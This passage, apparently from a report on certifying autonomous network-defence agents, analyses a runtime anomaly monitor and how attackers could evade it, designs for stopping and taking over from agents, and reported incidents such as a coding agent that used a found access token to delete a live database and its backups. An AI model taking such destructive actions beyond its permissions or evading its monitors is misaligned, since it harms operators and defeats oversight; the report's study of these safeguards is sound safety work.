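The jump between the top two rows is hard to explain if the probabilities follow the formula above. A probability between zero and 0.00001 requires a state and action that occurred together more than 100,000 times in a training set of only a million steps. It would be surprising if every Meander episode contained a rare result of such a common pair. The program may instead have divided each count by the total number of training steps, which would put any transition seen fewer than ten times below 0.00001. The paper's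 wording fits either calculation, and a certifier would need to know which was used before judging any threshold above zero.

The effect on reward is also unclear. Samaddar and colleagues report that the median reward moved towards zero, the best possible score, as the threshold rose. But at a threshold of zero, the monitor flagged only one B-line episode, and the reward against B-line was a single value, −1.2. The results may therefore cover only flagged episodes. If so, the median improved because a higher threshold added ordinary episodes to the count, not because the agent defended the network better.

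They then tested the monitor with an attacker who changed from Meander to B-line, again over 1,000 episodes. They report that the monitor flagged the change one step after it happened. In the same step, the agent restored the affected machine, and one step later it switched to its B-line strategy. Episodes had between zero and two flagged transitions. The monitor missed the change in episodes with none, and the paper does not say how many there were. Without the restore, the network kept moving into states that the monitor had not seen, even after the agent switched strategy.

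For the final test, Samaddar and colleagues made B-line an unknown attacker by removing the B-line strategy and training data. The monitor flagged many more transitions per episode, as it should. This is useful evidence, but it covers only one new attacker, and the paper again gives no overall detection rate. The paper also reports no test with the Sleep attacker, so the false-alarm rate on a quiet network is unknown.

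### From the simulator to an emulated network

What counts as "never seen" depends on how long the developers ran the simulator. In the project slides *Neurosymbolic Autonomous Agents for Cyber-Defense*, Koutsoukos (2025) reports results for a monitor trained on 1,000 episodes instead of 10,000. It flagged 128 of 1,000 Meander episodes and 13 of 1,000 B-line episodes. Training on 10,000 episodes reduced false alarms against the same attackers by a factor of about nine for Meander and 13 for B-line.

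The same slides describe a trial of one 50-step episode on a testbed of emulated machines. The testbed was built under DARPA's *CASTLE* programme, which develops cyber agents for security testing. In one example, the agent analysed a user machine, and two of the 52 bits changed in a way that had never followed that state and action in the simulator. The attacker was the familiar B-line, so the monitor had detected a difference between the simulator and the emulated network rather than a new threat. According to a status report on SoS-VO, a website for security research projects, the team used the monitor to study such differences. This may be the monitor's most practical use for a safety case, which has little evidence that the simulator matches the factory.

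The monitor can also come to treat errors in the simulator as normal. *CybORG++* (2024) describes bugs in the original CAGE 2 simulator that caused erratic agent behaviour and inconsistent results. It is unclear whether they affected the Vanderbilt experiments.

Koutsoukos also gives early results from four episodes in each environment. The agent recovered 92% of compromised machines in the emulator and 58% in the simulator. The slides also define a measure of how often the agent restored machines without good reason, but give no figures for it. A certifier concerned with harmful actions would need that measure more than the recovery rate.

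In slides from April 2026, Samaddar and colleagues repeat the monitor's 2024 results and still list evaluation on a real testbed as future work.

### A fallback that restores the machine

Samaddar and colleagues write that a trustworthy agent should detect situations it cannot handle and pass them to cyber experts, but the agent they built responds without involving a person. When the monitor flags a transition, the tree restores the affected machine to an earlier state that the designers consider safe. The paper does not explain how the agent decides which machine is affected when several have changed.

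None of the project's published results includes a handover to a person. Koutsoukos's slides for the project's opening meeting (2024) listed the effectiveness of "human-machine teaming" among the measures for evaluating the agent, but the later papers and slides don't report measuring it. *Learning Red Agent Policy from Observations for Neurosymbolic Autonomous Cyber Agents* (Samaddar, Neema and colleagues, 2026) extended the tree to predict the attacker's moves. If the tree has no model of the current attacker, it logs the transitions for later analysis but does not call a person.

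The CAGE 2 reward penalises restoring a machine because it interrupts legitimate users, as Potteiger, Samaddar and Koutsoukos (2026) explain in *Adaptive Cyber-Defense for Evolving Attacker Capabilities using Reinforcement Learning and Behavior Trees*. On a real server, a restore could also erase recent work and the evidence investigators need. Aircraft runtime assurance requires proof that the backup keeps the system in recoverable states, and the Vanderbilt experiments do not provide that proof for restoring machines.

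The number of flagged transitions is a poor measure of whether the fallback is safe. A restore returns the machine to a state that was common in training, so the transitions that follow are likely to be familiar. An agent that wiped every machine at the first sign of trouble might therefore score well while stopping the factory. A new attacker also produces many flags, each of which calls for another restore, so an intruder who learned to produce unfamiliar transitions could use the agent to keep a server out of service.

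The fallback would be fairly easy to replace because it occupies a single branch of the tree. At the factory, a flag could make the mode controller move the agent from Contain to Recommend and alert the person on call. The alert should include the state, the agent's last action, what followed and how often each had occurred in training. The agent might still restore user machines on its own, within a limit, but R1 and R2 would require approval for the operational server and the machines it depends on. However, the experiment without restores suggests that the agent may remain in unfamiliar states until somebody responds.

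### Harmless surprises and familiar attacks

Many unfamiliar events at the factory would be harmless. A month-end backup might look like an intruder's scan on several machines at once, in a combination that never occurred in training. The monitor would flag it, and the current fallback would restore a machine during the backup. Adding backups to the training data would fix that case, but new software and new working habits would keep creating similar ones.

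The monitor would also miss some important changes. Its 52 bits describe only thirteen machines, so a technician's laptop could join the network without changing any of the bits. The factory would still need a separate inventory check to enforce R3. The monitor also examines one transition at a time, so it would miss an attack made up of common steps in an unusual order unless one of those steps led to a state it had not seen.

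Familiar attacks can be dangerous too. Samaddar, Neema and colleagues ran their version of the agent for 10,000 steps against each attacker. B-line had full control of machines in 903 steps and Meander in 82, yet B-line was the attacker the monitor had flagged least often. The agent had seen B-line's behaviour many times in training but still could not always stop it.

The October 2026 paper by Potteiger, Samaddar and Koutsoukos shows how much worse a new attacker can be. The researchers used behaviour trees to reward simulated attackers for progressing through the stages of an attack, rather than to control the defender. They also gave some attackers two new moves: flooding a machine with traffic, and a stealthy break-in that routine monitoring detects 10% of the time instead of 95%. They tested the attackers against two existing defenders, the CAGE 2 winner and a newer agent called KEEP.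 Neither B-line nor Meander ever disrupted the operational server. The next table shows the share of time steps in which the trained attackers disrupted it.

| Attacker's new moves | CAGE 2 winner | KEEP | KEEP after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66% | 0% | 0% |
| Flooding | 61% | 43% | 0% |
| Stealthy break-in | 72% | 71% | 8% |
| Both | 67% | 63% | 0% |

The top row shows that the competition winner failed badly against an attacker with no new moves, which supports BAE's finding that this defender was highly exploitable. The result raises concern about the Vanderbilt agent because Koutsoukos describes it as based on that winner.

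The researchers did not test the monitor against these attackers, but the stealthy break-in would probably be hard for it to detect. The monitor relies on what the defender observes, and routine monitoring would miss the break-in nine times out of ten, so the transition could look like any other quiet step. Retraining helped KEEP a great deal, but a monitor like Vanderbilt's would need new data after its agent was retrained, because its counts come from running one particular agent.

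### Justifying the threshold to a certifier

Samaddar and colleagues chose a threshold of zero because the higher ones they tried flagged most episodes. This is sensible for an experiment, but it does not show that the unflagged transitions are safe.

A threshold of zero also treats weak and strong evidence alike. If the agent took an action 1,000 times in some state and a certain result never followed, the probability of that result is below about 0.3%, with 95% confidence (by the 3/n rule). If the agent took the action only ten times, the limit is 26%. The monitor flags the result in both cases, although in the second it may be ordinary. The monitor should therefore report the number of earlier cases with each flag.

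A better way to choose the threshold would start from the number of false alarms that staff can handle. The 15 flagged Meander episodes contain at least 15 flagged steps out of 100,000. If the factory agent acted once a minute, that rate would produce a false alarm about every five days. Suppose also that a dangerous new situation arises once in 100,000 steps, or about every ten weeks, and that the monitor detects 90% of them. The probability that a flag is real is then

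(0.9 × 0.00001) / (0.9 × 0.00001 + 0.00015) ≈ 6%

By the illustrative containment thresholds, 6% is well above the 0.4% needed to justify isolating a laptop but far below the 33% needed for the operational server. If restoring a machine is about as disruptive as isolating it, the same flag should lead to different fallbacks on different machines, but the current design uses one fallback for all of them.

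The false-alarm rate is easier to measure. Developers could set the threshold using one group of simulated days, including quiet ones, and a separate team could check the rate on another group. The 90% figure is much harder to support. The separate team would need a hidden collection of unfamiliar situations, such as software updates, failed machines and attackers trained to defeat the agent, and would have to report misses separately for each kind. The figure would still apply only to the kinds of situation the team included. An intruder with a stolen copy of the monitor could look up which transitions it treats as familiar and try to use only those.

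## Three outages and the return to manual control

Many of the fallbacks suggested so far end with a person taking charge of the network, as does the proposed response to an unfamiliar event. Three large outages show how hard that can be. In each, ordinary automation or a routine command damaged a live system, and engineers had to repair it themselves. None involved a learning agent or an attacker.

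### CrowdStrike, July 2024

CrowdStrike's Falcon software watches computers for signs of attack. On Windows, part of it runs in the kernel, the core of the operating system, where a fault can crash the whole machine. CrowdStrike releases new versions of the program in stages, and customers can choose to stay one or two versions behind. It also sends out small configuration files with rules for recognising suspicious behaviour, but until July 2024 it did not release these in stages.

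The failure began with a feature that CrowdStrike added in February 2024 to detect attacks that misuse named pipes, which Windows programs use to exchange data. According to CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024), the feature's definition listed 21 input fields, but the program supplied only 20 values. Every test rule had a wildcard in the last field, and so did the first rules that customers received. A wildcard matches everything, so the program never had to read the missing value, and the mismatch caused no trouble for almost five months.

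CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) gives the sequence.

| Date and time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 28 February | CrowdStrike releases the program version with the new feature |
| 5 March | The feature passes a stress test, and the first rule goes to customers |
| 8 to 24 April | Three more rules go out and work normally |
| 19 July, 04:09 | Two more rules go out, one of which needs the value in field 21 |
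| 19 July, 05:27 | CrowdStrike withdraws the faulty file |

When a computer applied the new rule, the program looked for a twenty-first value in a list of 20, read memory beyond the end of the list and crashed Windows. A separate checking program, the Content Validator, had approved the rule because it used the same incorrect definition, which specified 21 values. CrowdStrike released the rule because the feature had passed its stress test, the validator had approved the rule and four earlier rules had worked. None of this evidence revealed the fault. A long run of clean trials could mislead the factory agent's owner in the same way if none included the condition that makes the agent fail.

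CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes, which protected computers that had not yet received it. By then the file had crashed about 8.5 million computers, under 1% of all Windows devices, according to a Microsoft estimate in TechTarget's *CrowdStrike*. Many could not download the correction because they crashed again each time they started. CrowdStrike's *Statement on Falcon Content Update for Windows Hosts* gave customers a workaround for computers that could not stay online. Someone had to start each one in a recovery mode and delete the faulty file. The usual remote repair tools did not work because they need Windows to be running.

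By 29 July, ten days later, the number of Windows sensors online was about 99% of what it had been before the update. That figure includes computers that never crashed, so it does not measure how many of those that did were working again.

The outage also exposes a weakness in certification. CrowdStrike puts every new Windows version of the program through a Microsoft certification scheme, which tests it with the configuration files that exist at the time. The certificate for the February version therefore could not cover a file written in July. A certified defence agent would have the same gap if its developer could later change its detection rules, thresholds or instructions without retesting it. CrowdStrike has since begun testing every new rule, releasing rules to gradually larger groups and letting customers choose when to accept them.

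### Amazon Web Services, October 2025

Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing business, runs a database service called DynamoDB, on which many of its other services depend. Programs reach DynamoDB by looking up its name in the domain name system (DNS), the internet's address book. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* explains how the company keeps DynamoDB's DNS records current. A program called the DNS Planner writes plans listing which machines should receive traffic. Three copies of another program, the DNS Enactor, apply the plans independently, so that if one fails, the others can continue.

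Late on 19 October 2025, two Enactors in AWS's Northern Virginia region interfered with each other.

1. The first Enactor checked that its plan was newer than the one in force, then met unusually long delays while applying it.
2. The Planner produced many newer plans in the meantime, and the second Enactor applied one of them.
3. The first Enactor finally reached DynamoDB's main record and replaced the newer plan with its old one. Its check was out of date by then.
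4. The second Enactor began its routine clean-up and deleted the old plan, which was now the active one. This removed every address from the record.
5. The deletion left the system in an inconsistent state, in which no Enactor could apply another plan.

The factory's mode controller could fail in the same way. It might verify an isolation, wait for a busy switch and apply the change after someone has altered the network. To prevent this, it should repeat the check immediately before each change and block other changes until that change is complete.

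| Time (Pacific) | Event |
|---|---|
| 23:48 | The record empties, and new connections to DynamoDB fail |
| 00:38 | Engineers identify the DNS record as the cause |
| 01:15 | Temporary fixes bring back important internal tools |
| 02:25 | Engineers finish restoring the DNS records |
| 04:14 | Engineers limit incoming work and begin restarting the system that manages physical servers |
| 09:36 | Engineers switch off an automatic process that is removing healthy equipment |
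| 14:20 | The disruption ends |

Engineers repaired the original fault in 2 hours 37 minutes, but the after-effects lasted almost 12 hours more. While DynamoDB was unavailable, the system that manages AWS's physical servers gradually lost its registrations with them. It then tried to renew all the registrations, but so many were waiting that each attempt expired before it finished. AWS had no established procedure for recovering from this, so its engineers tried several measures before finding one that worked.

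The process AWS switched off at 09:36 closely resembles a defence agent isolating a clean server. AWS uses load balancers to spread traffic across machines, and a health-checking program removes any that appear faulty. That morning it was testing new machines before their network settings had arrived, so it repeatedly marked healthy equipment as faulty. AWS's monitoring detected the problem at 06:52, but the automatic removals continued another 2 hours 44 minutes. Switching them off brought the healthy equipment back. AWS is now adding a limit on how much capacity a load balancer can remove in this way, similar to the limit on the factory agent's isolations.

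AWS also disabled the Planner and the Enactors worldwide until it could fix the fault. Its customers had less control, because some could not sign in to the AWS management console until 01:25 and none could open a support case until 02:40. A factory whose plan for manual control depended on that console would have had to wait.

### Facebook, October 2021

Facebook's data centres communicate over a private network called the backbone. On 4 October 2021, during routine maintenance, someone issued a command meant to assess the backbone's capacity, but it disconnected every data centre. Facebook (2021) explains that an auditing tool should have blocked the command, but a bug in the tool let it through. The network verifier at the factory would have the same job, and a single bug in it could also let through a command that disconnects the network.

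An automatic safeguard then made the outage worse. Facebook's DNS servers stop advertising themselves to the rest of the internet when they cannot reach a data centre, because this usually means their own connection is faulty. With the backbone down, they all withdrew their advertisements at once, so nobody outside could find them even though they were still running. Identical defence agents could also fail together if each isolated its own machine whenever it lost contact with a central server.

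Facebook's report gives no clock times, but the internet company Cloudflare observed the effects from outside. Martinho and Strickx report in *Understanding how Facebook disappeared from the Internet* that Facebook's routes began changing at about 15:40 UTC and its domain name stopped resolving about ten minutes later. The name became available again at 21:20, about five hours and 40 minutes after the routes began changing.

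When the network failed, engineers lost their usual remote access, and their "out-of-band" connection, a separate route for emergencies, was down too. The loss of DNS disabled many of the tools they would have used to investigate. Facebook sent people to the data centres, where physical security slowed their entry and made the routers difficult to alter even by hand. Facebook considers better everyday security worth a slower recovery from rare accidents. The factory would face a similar choice, because a lock that keeps intruders away from the mode controller will also delay staff.

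Restoring everything at once could have caused new failures, since some data centres were using tens of megawatts less power than normal. Facebook's staff knew how to bring the load back gradually because they had practised in "storm" drills, in which the company takes a service, a data centre or a whole region offline, and this part of the recovery went well. The drills had never included the loss of the entire backbone, which took hours to restore.

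### AI agents that changed live systems

More recently, AI agents have reportedly caused outages, though the evidence is weaker and neither of the agents below was defending a network. In December 2025, AWS engineers let the company's coding agent, Kiro, change a live system. Citing a Financial Times report, The Decoder writes that the agent chose to "delete and recreate the environment", which interrupted a customer-facing system for 13 hours. Citing the same report, Landymore adds in *Amazon’s Blundering AI Caused Multiple AWS Outages* that the agent had an operator's permissions and that no second person approved the change.

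Amazon blames a person for misconfiguring access controls and argues that any tool, or a manual action, could have caused the same problem. It says the outage affected only a service for tracking costs, in one of its 39 regions. The two accounts differ over whether to blame the AI, but both describe permissions that were too broad. Since the outage, Amazon has required a second person to review access to live systems.

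The account of an April 2026 outage comes almost entirely from Jer Crane, the founder of the car-rental software company PocketOS. He reported that Cursor, a coding agent running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the company's live database and its backups in nine seconds. According to The Indian Express' *‘No warning, no confirmation’*, the agent encountered mismatched log-in credentials during a routine task, found an access token elsewhere and used it to delete the data. IBTimes UK's *Startup Says AI Agent Went Rogue, Deleted Database, and Broke Live Systems* reports that systems were down for more than 30 hours.

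Crane also published an explanation that the agent wrote afterwards, but this is poor evidence of why it acted, because a language model can write a plausible but false explanation. If the rest of his account is right, nobody could have taken over in time. A token with fewer permissions would have prevented the deletion, and a backup that the token could not access would have shortened the recovery.

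In November 2026, a series of outages hit American banks, air traffic control and the National Security Agency, among others. *'It's not fine'* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports that officials and companies played down AI agents as a cause and mostly blamed faulty updates, misconfigured systems and technical errors. *'A failure of implementation'* (Forlini, 2026) reports that a spokesperson for Senator Mark Warner saw an indirect role for AI, linking the bank and NSA failures to botched fixes for security flaws that AI tools had found. JPMorgan Chase, one of the banks, attributed its outage to an internal software bug.

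These outages raise doubts about human approval as a safeguard, although they are not evidence of agents damaging live systems. Cliff Steinhauer of the National Cybersecurity Alliance told Forlini that there are so many fixes that staff cannot always test each one fully. An agent that only recommends changes could put the factory's night operator under the same pressure. With 40 recommendations to review during an attack, the operator may approve a harmful one without checking what depends on the affected machine.

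### What people need in order to take over

Staff need a way to reach the equipment that does not depend on the network they are trying to repair. Facebook had a separate connection and still lost it, so the factory's owner should test the backup connection instead of relying on a diagram. This connection could run through a console wired directly to the mode controller and the switches. The console should have printed instructions and its own local account, since the password server may be down or isolated. It would also be very useful to an intruder, so it should stay in a locked room and raise an alert whenever anyone uses it.

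They also need a way to stop every copy of the agent. A stop command will not reach a copy that has lost its connection, so each copy could instead hold a permission that expires after a few minutes unless the mode controller renews it. An isolated copy would then soon lose the power to make changes. This would suit a factory, but it would defeat the purpose of the NATO design, which has to keep defending a vehicle while an enemy jams its radio. The owner of such a vehicle would have to accept that nobody can stop the agent remotely for part of the mission.

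Stopping an agent does not reverse what it has done, as CrowdStrike's customers found. Staff therefore need a record of each change, the settings it replaced, whether it is still in force and how to undo it. They should keep this record on a separate machine, where the agent can add entries but not edit them. They should also compare the record with the settings on the switches, because a change may have failed halfway.

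Even with a good record of an outage, it can take days to work out what happened. After US flights stopped nationwide on 13 November 2026, officials gave several explanations, including an overloaded network and a new router. The Los Angeles Times reports that four days later the transportation secretary said officials were still unclear about the root cause.

Restarting the agent needs as much care as stopping it. Eurasia Review's *The Cloud Is Back, Who Lets The AI Act Again?*, an opinion piece about Microsoft's outage that month, warns that an agent may blindly retry an unfinished task when its connection returns. It contrasts this with the city council in Hamilton, New Zealand, which kept its online services closed over a weekend and reopened them one at a time after checking them. The slow Enactor caused the AWS outage by blindly completing an old task. A defence agent should discard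 any plan it made before the stop and examine the network again, since the machine it meant to isolate may now be clean.

### Skills that fade when automation works

The loss of skill that SACE warns about is a central subject of *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a paper by the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge about people who supervise automated industrial plants. Designers automate the tasks they can, which leaves the operator with the unusual problems and little practice. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in training because their operators intervene so rarely.

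A current proposal for AI agents would create the same conditions. *Wild AI-related reliability incidents are coming* (Hochstein, 2026) discusses the software engineer Boris Tane's argument that agents should respond first when a company's systems fail, and should call a person only for problems they cannot solve. Engineers would get fewer calls at night, but every call would be difficult, and they would no longer learn from the easy ones. Tane wants the agent to hand over the evidence it gathered, which would save time if its investigation was sound. If the agent had misunderstood the problem, the engineer would start with the same misunderstanding.

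Later research on pilots suggests that cognitive skills fade more than manual ones. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014), Stephen Casner and colleagues had 16 airline pilots fly a Boeing 747 simulator with different amounts of automation. The pilots' ability to scan the instruments and control the aircraft by hand was mostly intact, even if they seldom practised. They had more trouble with cognitive tasks, such as tracking their position without a map display or recognising that an instrument had failed.

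The study was small, and network defence is a different job. But if security staff lose skills in the same way, they will still know how to reconnect a machine and will struggle to decide which one to reconnect. A test of whether they remember the commands would not detect that difficulty.

Engineers at AWS and Facebook repaired faults that their automation could not, which counts against Kott's view that live human intervention will probably make things worse. But these repairs are weak evidence about the factory, because both companies employ specialists who work on these systems every day, and nobody was trying to obstruct them. A factory's night operator may never have handled a serious intrusion. The owner could keep staff in practice by leaving the agent in Recommend for one shift a week and having the operator decide on each alert before seeing the agent's advice. Containment would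 be slower on that shift, so the owner should have extra staff on duty.

### Takeover time and attacker speed

| Outage | First important step by staff | Recovery |
|---|---|---|
| CrowdStrike | Withdrew the file after 78 minutes | About 99% of sensors online after ten days |
| AWS | Identified the cause after 50 minutes | DNS restored after 2 hours 37 minutes, disruption over after 14 hours 32 minutes |
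| Facebook | No time published | Name available again after about 5 hours 40 minutes |

The average criminal intruder takes 29 minutes to reach a second machine, and so would have reached one before AWS's engineers found the cause of their outage. The comparison is rough, because these were exceptional failures of enormous systems and a second machine is rarely an intruder's final target. A factory with thirteen machines should be easier to repair. But attackers are also automating more of their work. In November 2026, the FBI warned that criminals and state-aligned hackers were using ARTEX, an open-source platform built on language models, to automate intrusions, according to the Los Angeles Times.

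Let T be the time from the moment the agent stops until staff can contain the next infected machine, and A the time from that same moment until the attacker reaches a service that the owner must protect. Manual control works as a fallback only if

T < A

T includes the time taken to notice that the agent has stopped, work out what it changed, get access to the equipment and carry out the containment. If finding the right key takes half an hour, T is longer than half an hour, however fast the final command is.

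Comparing the averages of T and A can understate the risk. Suppose T averages 25 minutes and A averages 40, but one takeover in five lasts more than an hour and one attack in five succeeds in under 30 minutes. If the two are independent, a takeover that slow will coincide with an attack that fast in about one attack in 25, and staff will be far too late. Attackers can raise that rate by striking at night, when takeovers are slowest. The owner should therefore compare slow takeovers with fast attacks.

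Manual control is not a safe fallback if the fastest plausible attack would finish before staff could act, if nobody qualified is on duty, if staff can reach the equipment only through the network under attack, or if the agent has changed more machines than staff can repair by hand. In any of these cases, the agent needs a preset fallback that works without a person.

For the factory, this could be a firewall rule that blocks traffic from the five user machines to the rest of the network. The mode controller would apply it if the agent stopped while an alert was open. Office staff would lose access to the enterprise servers, but production would continue if the map of dependencies was right. The rule would lengthen A by making the attacker find another route, giving staff more time. It would not help if the attacker already controlled an enterprise server. An intruder could also trigger the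 rule to interrupt office work, though the owner may still prefer that interruption to an unprotected operational server.

### Drills that a certifier could run

The most informative drill would stop the agent in the middle of a simulated attack, at a time staff don't know in advance. Testers could run it on a copy of the factory network, with the people who work the night shift. By then the agent should have made several changes, at least one of them wrong, so that staff have to decide which to keep. The times below are invented.

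| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 02:00 | The attacker takes over user machines 1 and 3 |
| 02:06 | The agent isolates user machine 1 and, by mistake, user machine 4 |
| 02:08 | The testers stop the agent |
| 02:17 | The operator notices |
| 02:29 | The operator reaches the switches through the separate console |
| 02:36 | The operator has a correct list of the isolated machines |
| 02:44 | The operator isolates user machine 3 |

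The takeover lasted 36 minutes. Suppose professional attackers, starting from user machine 3 with no agent running, reached the operational server in 25 minutes on their fastest attempt. The factory fails the drill, even though the operator made no mistakes. If the firewall rule lengthens the fastest attack to three hours, the same takeover passes. The testers should still record how long user machine 4 stayed isolated, because isolating it was the agent's own harmful action.

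Shorter tests could cover the other requirements.

| What to test | What the testers do | What counts as failure |
|---|---|---|
| Separate access | Disconnect the main network, DNS and the password server during planned downtime | Staff cannot reach the mode controller and every switch |
| Stopping the agent | Order a stop while one copy is offline and another has changes waiting | Any copy changes a setting after its permission should have expired |
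| The record | Compare the list of changes with the settings on the equipment | A change is missing, or its status is wrong |
| Restarting | Restart the agent after the network has changed | The agent carries out a plan from before the stop |
| Approval under pressure | Mix a few harmful recommendations into a long list | The operator approves more of them than from a short list |
| Skill | Have staff investigate attacks without the agent every few months | They are slower or less accurate than before the agent arrived |

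The access test has to run on the real network, because a copy would not reveal a broken cable, a missing key or an emergency console that depends on the factory's own password server. The skill test needs a baseline, so the owner must test staff's skills before the agent goes into service.

A feasible number of drills cannot establish a low failure rate. If staff finish in time in 20 out of 20 independent drills, their chance of failing the next one could still be as high as 14%, with 95% confidence. Lowering that limit to 5% would require 59 drills without a failure. At one a week, that would take more than a year, during which the staff and the network would change. It would be more practical to use drills to find faults, and to choose a preset fallback that holds for several times as long as the slowest takeover.

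The certifier should also choose some of the failures, because the people who run a network may not think to test the loss of something they regard as permanent. Facebook, for example, had not thought to test the loss of its backbone. A pass applies only to the team that took part, so if the factory replaces its night operator, the new one should take the drill before the agent runs on that shift.

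## Which rules and authorities could certify these agents

No law in the European Union, the United Kingdom or the United States yet requires drills like these or certification of cyber defence agents. A company can buy an agent, give it permission to isolate machines and switch it on without proving to an outside authority that the agent is safe. The EU's law on artificial intelligence and the US military's policy on autonomous weapons each make an exception for cybersecurity, though both look as if they should apply.

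### The EU AI Act and software used only for cybersecurity

The EU's AI Act of 2024 places its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems. Suppliers of these systems must manage risks, keep records, allow for human oversight and achieve suitable accuracy and robustness. A system can count as high-risk if it is a "safety component" of critical infrastructure, such as a water supply or an electricity grid.

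Recital 55, one of the explanatory notes before the law's articles, describes these components as ones that directly protect the physical integrity of infrastructure or the safety of people and property, such as systems for monitoring water pressure. It excludes components "intended to be used solely for cybersecurity purposes", according to the wording reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya.

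The recital does not state a reason for this exclusion, but its definition suggests one. A pipe may burst if a pressure monitor fails, whereas if intrusion detection fails, an attacker still has to get in and do something harmful. The EU also has a separate law on the security of digital products, so the exclusion avoids some duplication.

This reasoning works for software that only monitors networks. The European Commission gives security monitoring of energy grid networks as an example of a system outside the high-risk category. But an agent that wrongly isolates the computer controlling a pumping station can directly interrupt the water supply, with no attacker involved.

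Classification also depends heavily on the supplier's stated purpose. The Commission treats AI as high-risk if it looks for anomalies in a grid's operating data to support decisions about power distribution or shutdowns. Very similar software could therefore be high-risk if its supplier sells it to keep the grid stable, but not if the supplier sells it to catch intruders.

An amendment in July 2026, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), made the legal position of agents that act less certain. It ties a "safety function" to the purpose the supplier intends, but it also classes AI systems as safety components if their failure "would endanger health and safety". SRD Rechtsanwälte's *High-Risk AI under the EU AI Act* describes these as alternative routes, the first based on purpose and the second on consequences. A defence agent at a water company might meet only the second.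 Recitals help courts interpret a law but cannot override its articles, so the agent's supplier could not safely rely on recital 55 alone.

The factory agent is easier to classify. McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* summarises three conditions in the Commission's draft guidelines of May 2026. The system must be a safety component, help run one of the listed kinds of infrastructure, and be used by an organisation that the government has designated as a critical entity. An ordinary factory fails the second condition and probably the third.

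Another route covers AI built into regulated products. Digital Watch's *AI cybersecurity in devices deemed high-risk by European Commission* reports that the Commission once interpreted this route broadly for wireless devices. The July amendment probably narrows it, because a product no longer qualifies if it needs outside assessment only because of risks unrelated to health and safety.

The high-risk duties will apply to infrastructure from 2 December 2027 and to safety components in regulated products from 2 August 2028, according to Mondaq's *EU AI Act News*. McCann FitzGerald says infrastructure systems already in use by 2 December 2027 are exempt unless their design changes significantly, although public authorities must comply by August 2030. A water company that installed an agent in November 2027 would therefore need to know whether retraining it counts as a significant change.

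Most infrastructure systems would not need an independent certifier even if they were classified as high-risk, because the AI Act lets their suppliers check their own compliance.

### The US directive on autonomous weapons

The US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Directive 3000.09, 2023) governs weapons that can select and attack targets without further human action. It does not apply to "autonomous or semi-autonomous cyberspace capabilities". An earlier version listed in GlobalSpec's catalogue of technical standards had a similar exclusion, so this is probably deliberate.

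The directive lists its exclusions without giving reasons. Its purpose is to reduce failures that lead to "unintended engagements", such as a missile striking the wrong target, and disconnecting a computer is a different sort of harm. The directive also excludes systems that are not weapons, so a purely defensive agent might fall outside it anyway.

Because of the exclusion, several requirements that would suit cyber defence agents well do not apply to them. Autonomous weapons must work against adversaries who adapt and take countermeasures. They must finish an engagement within the time and area their commander intended, or else stop or ask the operator for further input. Their controls must make clear which actions the operator has to take and which the system will take by itself.

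Most autonomous weapons also need approval from three senior officials before formal development, and from three before deployment. They need both approvals again if the algorithms, mission, operating environment, targets or expected countermeasures change beyond what the original approval covered. Under a similar rule, the factory agent might need fresh approval after intruders began planting false alerts, even if nobody had changed the agent.

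The directive exempts weapons that defend bases or crewed vehicles against very fast or overwhelming attacks from the senior review, provided that an operator supervises them and they target objects rather than people. A cyber version of the directive could allow quicker approval for isolating user machines and keep the full review for the operational server.

### What the Cyber Resilience Act will test

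The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, also passed in 2024, comes closer to certifying defence agents. It covers digital products sold in the EU, including software. Suppliers of intrusion prevention systems will need an outside assessment of their products. Suppliers of network management systems may assess their own products only if they fully apply recognised standards.

A product's category depends on its core function. An agent sold to detect and stop intruders would probably count as an intrusion prevention system. One that plans a response and sends instructions to other companies' firewalls might count as a network management system or as an ordinary product, which needs no outside assessment. The law does not cover agents that a company builds solely for its own use or that a supplier develops exclusively for national defence.

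Since 11 September 2026, suppliers have had to report actively exploited vulnerabilities and severe security incidents. Most other duties, including the product assessments, start on 11 December 2027. A product sold before then is exempt from those later duties unless the supplier substantially modifies it.

The assessments will mainly test whether the product is secure. The supplier must keep known exploitable vulnerabilities out of the product, prevent unauthorised access and provide security updates. An agent could meet all these requirements and still repeatedly isolate an operational server by mistake.

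One requirement is that suppliers minimise a product's negative effects on the availability of services provided by other devices or networks. An assessor could apply this to mistaken containment, but the requirement sets no numerical limit and seems better suited to hijacked devices that flood others with traffic.

Under the July 2026 amendment to the AI Act, a high-risk AI system that meets the relevant conditions in the Cyber Resilience Act automatically satisfies the AI Act's cybersecurity requirements. The provider must still show accuracy and robustness separately, and these matter more for mistaken isolations.

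### Defence policy, authorisation and international guidance

Outside the EU, the rules and guidance mostly concern how organisations manage AI or accept its risks. The table compares them with the Cyber Resilience Act.

| Rule or guidance | Who must follow it | What it tests |
|---|---|---|
| EU Cyber Resilience Act | Suppliers of digital products sold in the EU | The product, mainly its security |
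| UK JSP 936 | The Ministry of Defence | Mainly the organisation and its development process |
| US authorisation to operate | Federal agencies | The product as installed, mainly its security controls |
| Guidance on AI in operational technology, December 2025 | Nobody, because it is advice | Neither |
| Guidance on agentic AI, May 2026 | Nobody, because it is advice | Neither |

JSP 936, the Ministry of Defence's policy on "dependable" AI, was published in November 2024. It covers the whole life of an AI system, including its data, testing, safety and security, and makes senior staff responsible for how their organisations use AI. A military team developing a defence agent would have to show that it had managed these properly. The policy does not set a maximum rate of harmful actions or create a certificate for cyber defence agents. An agent on a ship could therefore have to comply with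 this policy and also have a safety case.

US authorisation to operate applies to a particular system in a particular setting. An agency selects security controls from a catalogue, implements them and has them assessed. A senior official then decides whether to accept the remaining risk. The controls cover matters such as access, logging and recovery plans. They do not specifically measure how often an agent's own decisions interrupt a service, although the official could demand that evidence before signing. Private companies such as the factory's owner do not need this authorisation for their own networks.

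The December 2025 guidance is the most relevant to the factory because it covers operational technology, the computers that control physical equipment. In it, cybersecurity agencies from the United States, Australia and several other countries advise owners to keep people responsible for safety, test AI before using it and plan for its failure. They also warn against letting language models make safety decisions. The precautions are sensible, but nobody checks whether a factory has followed them.

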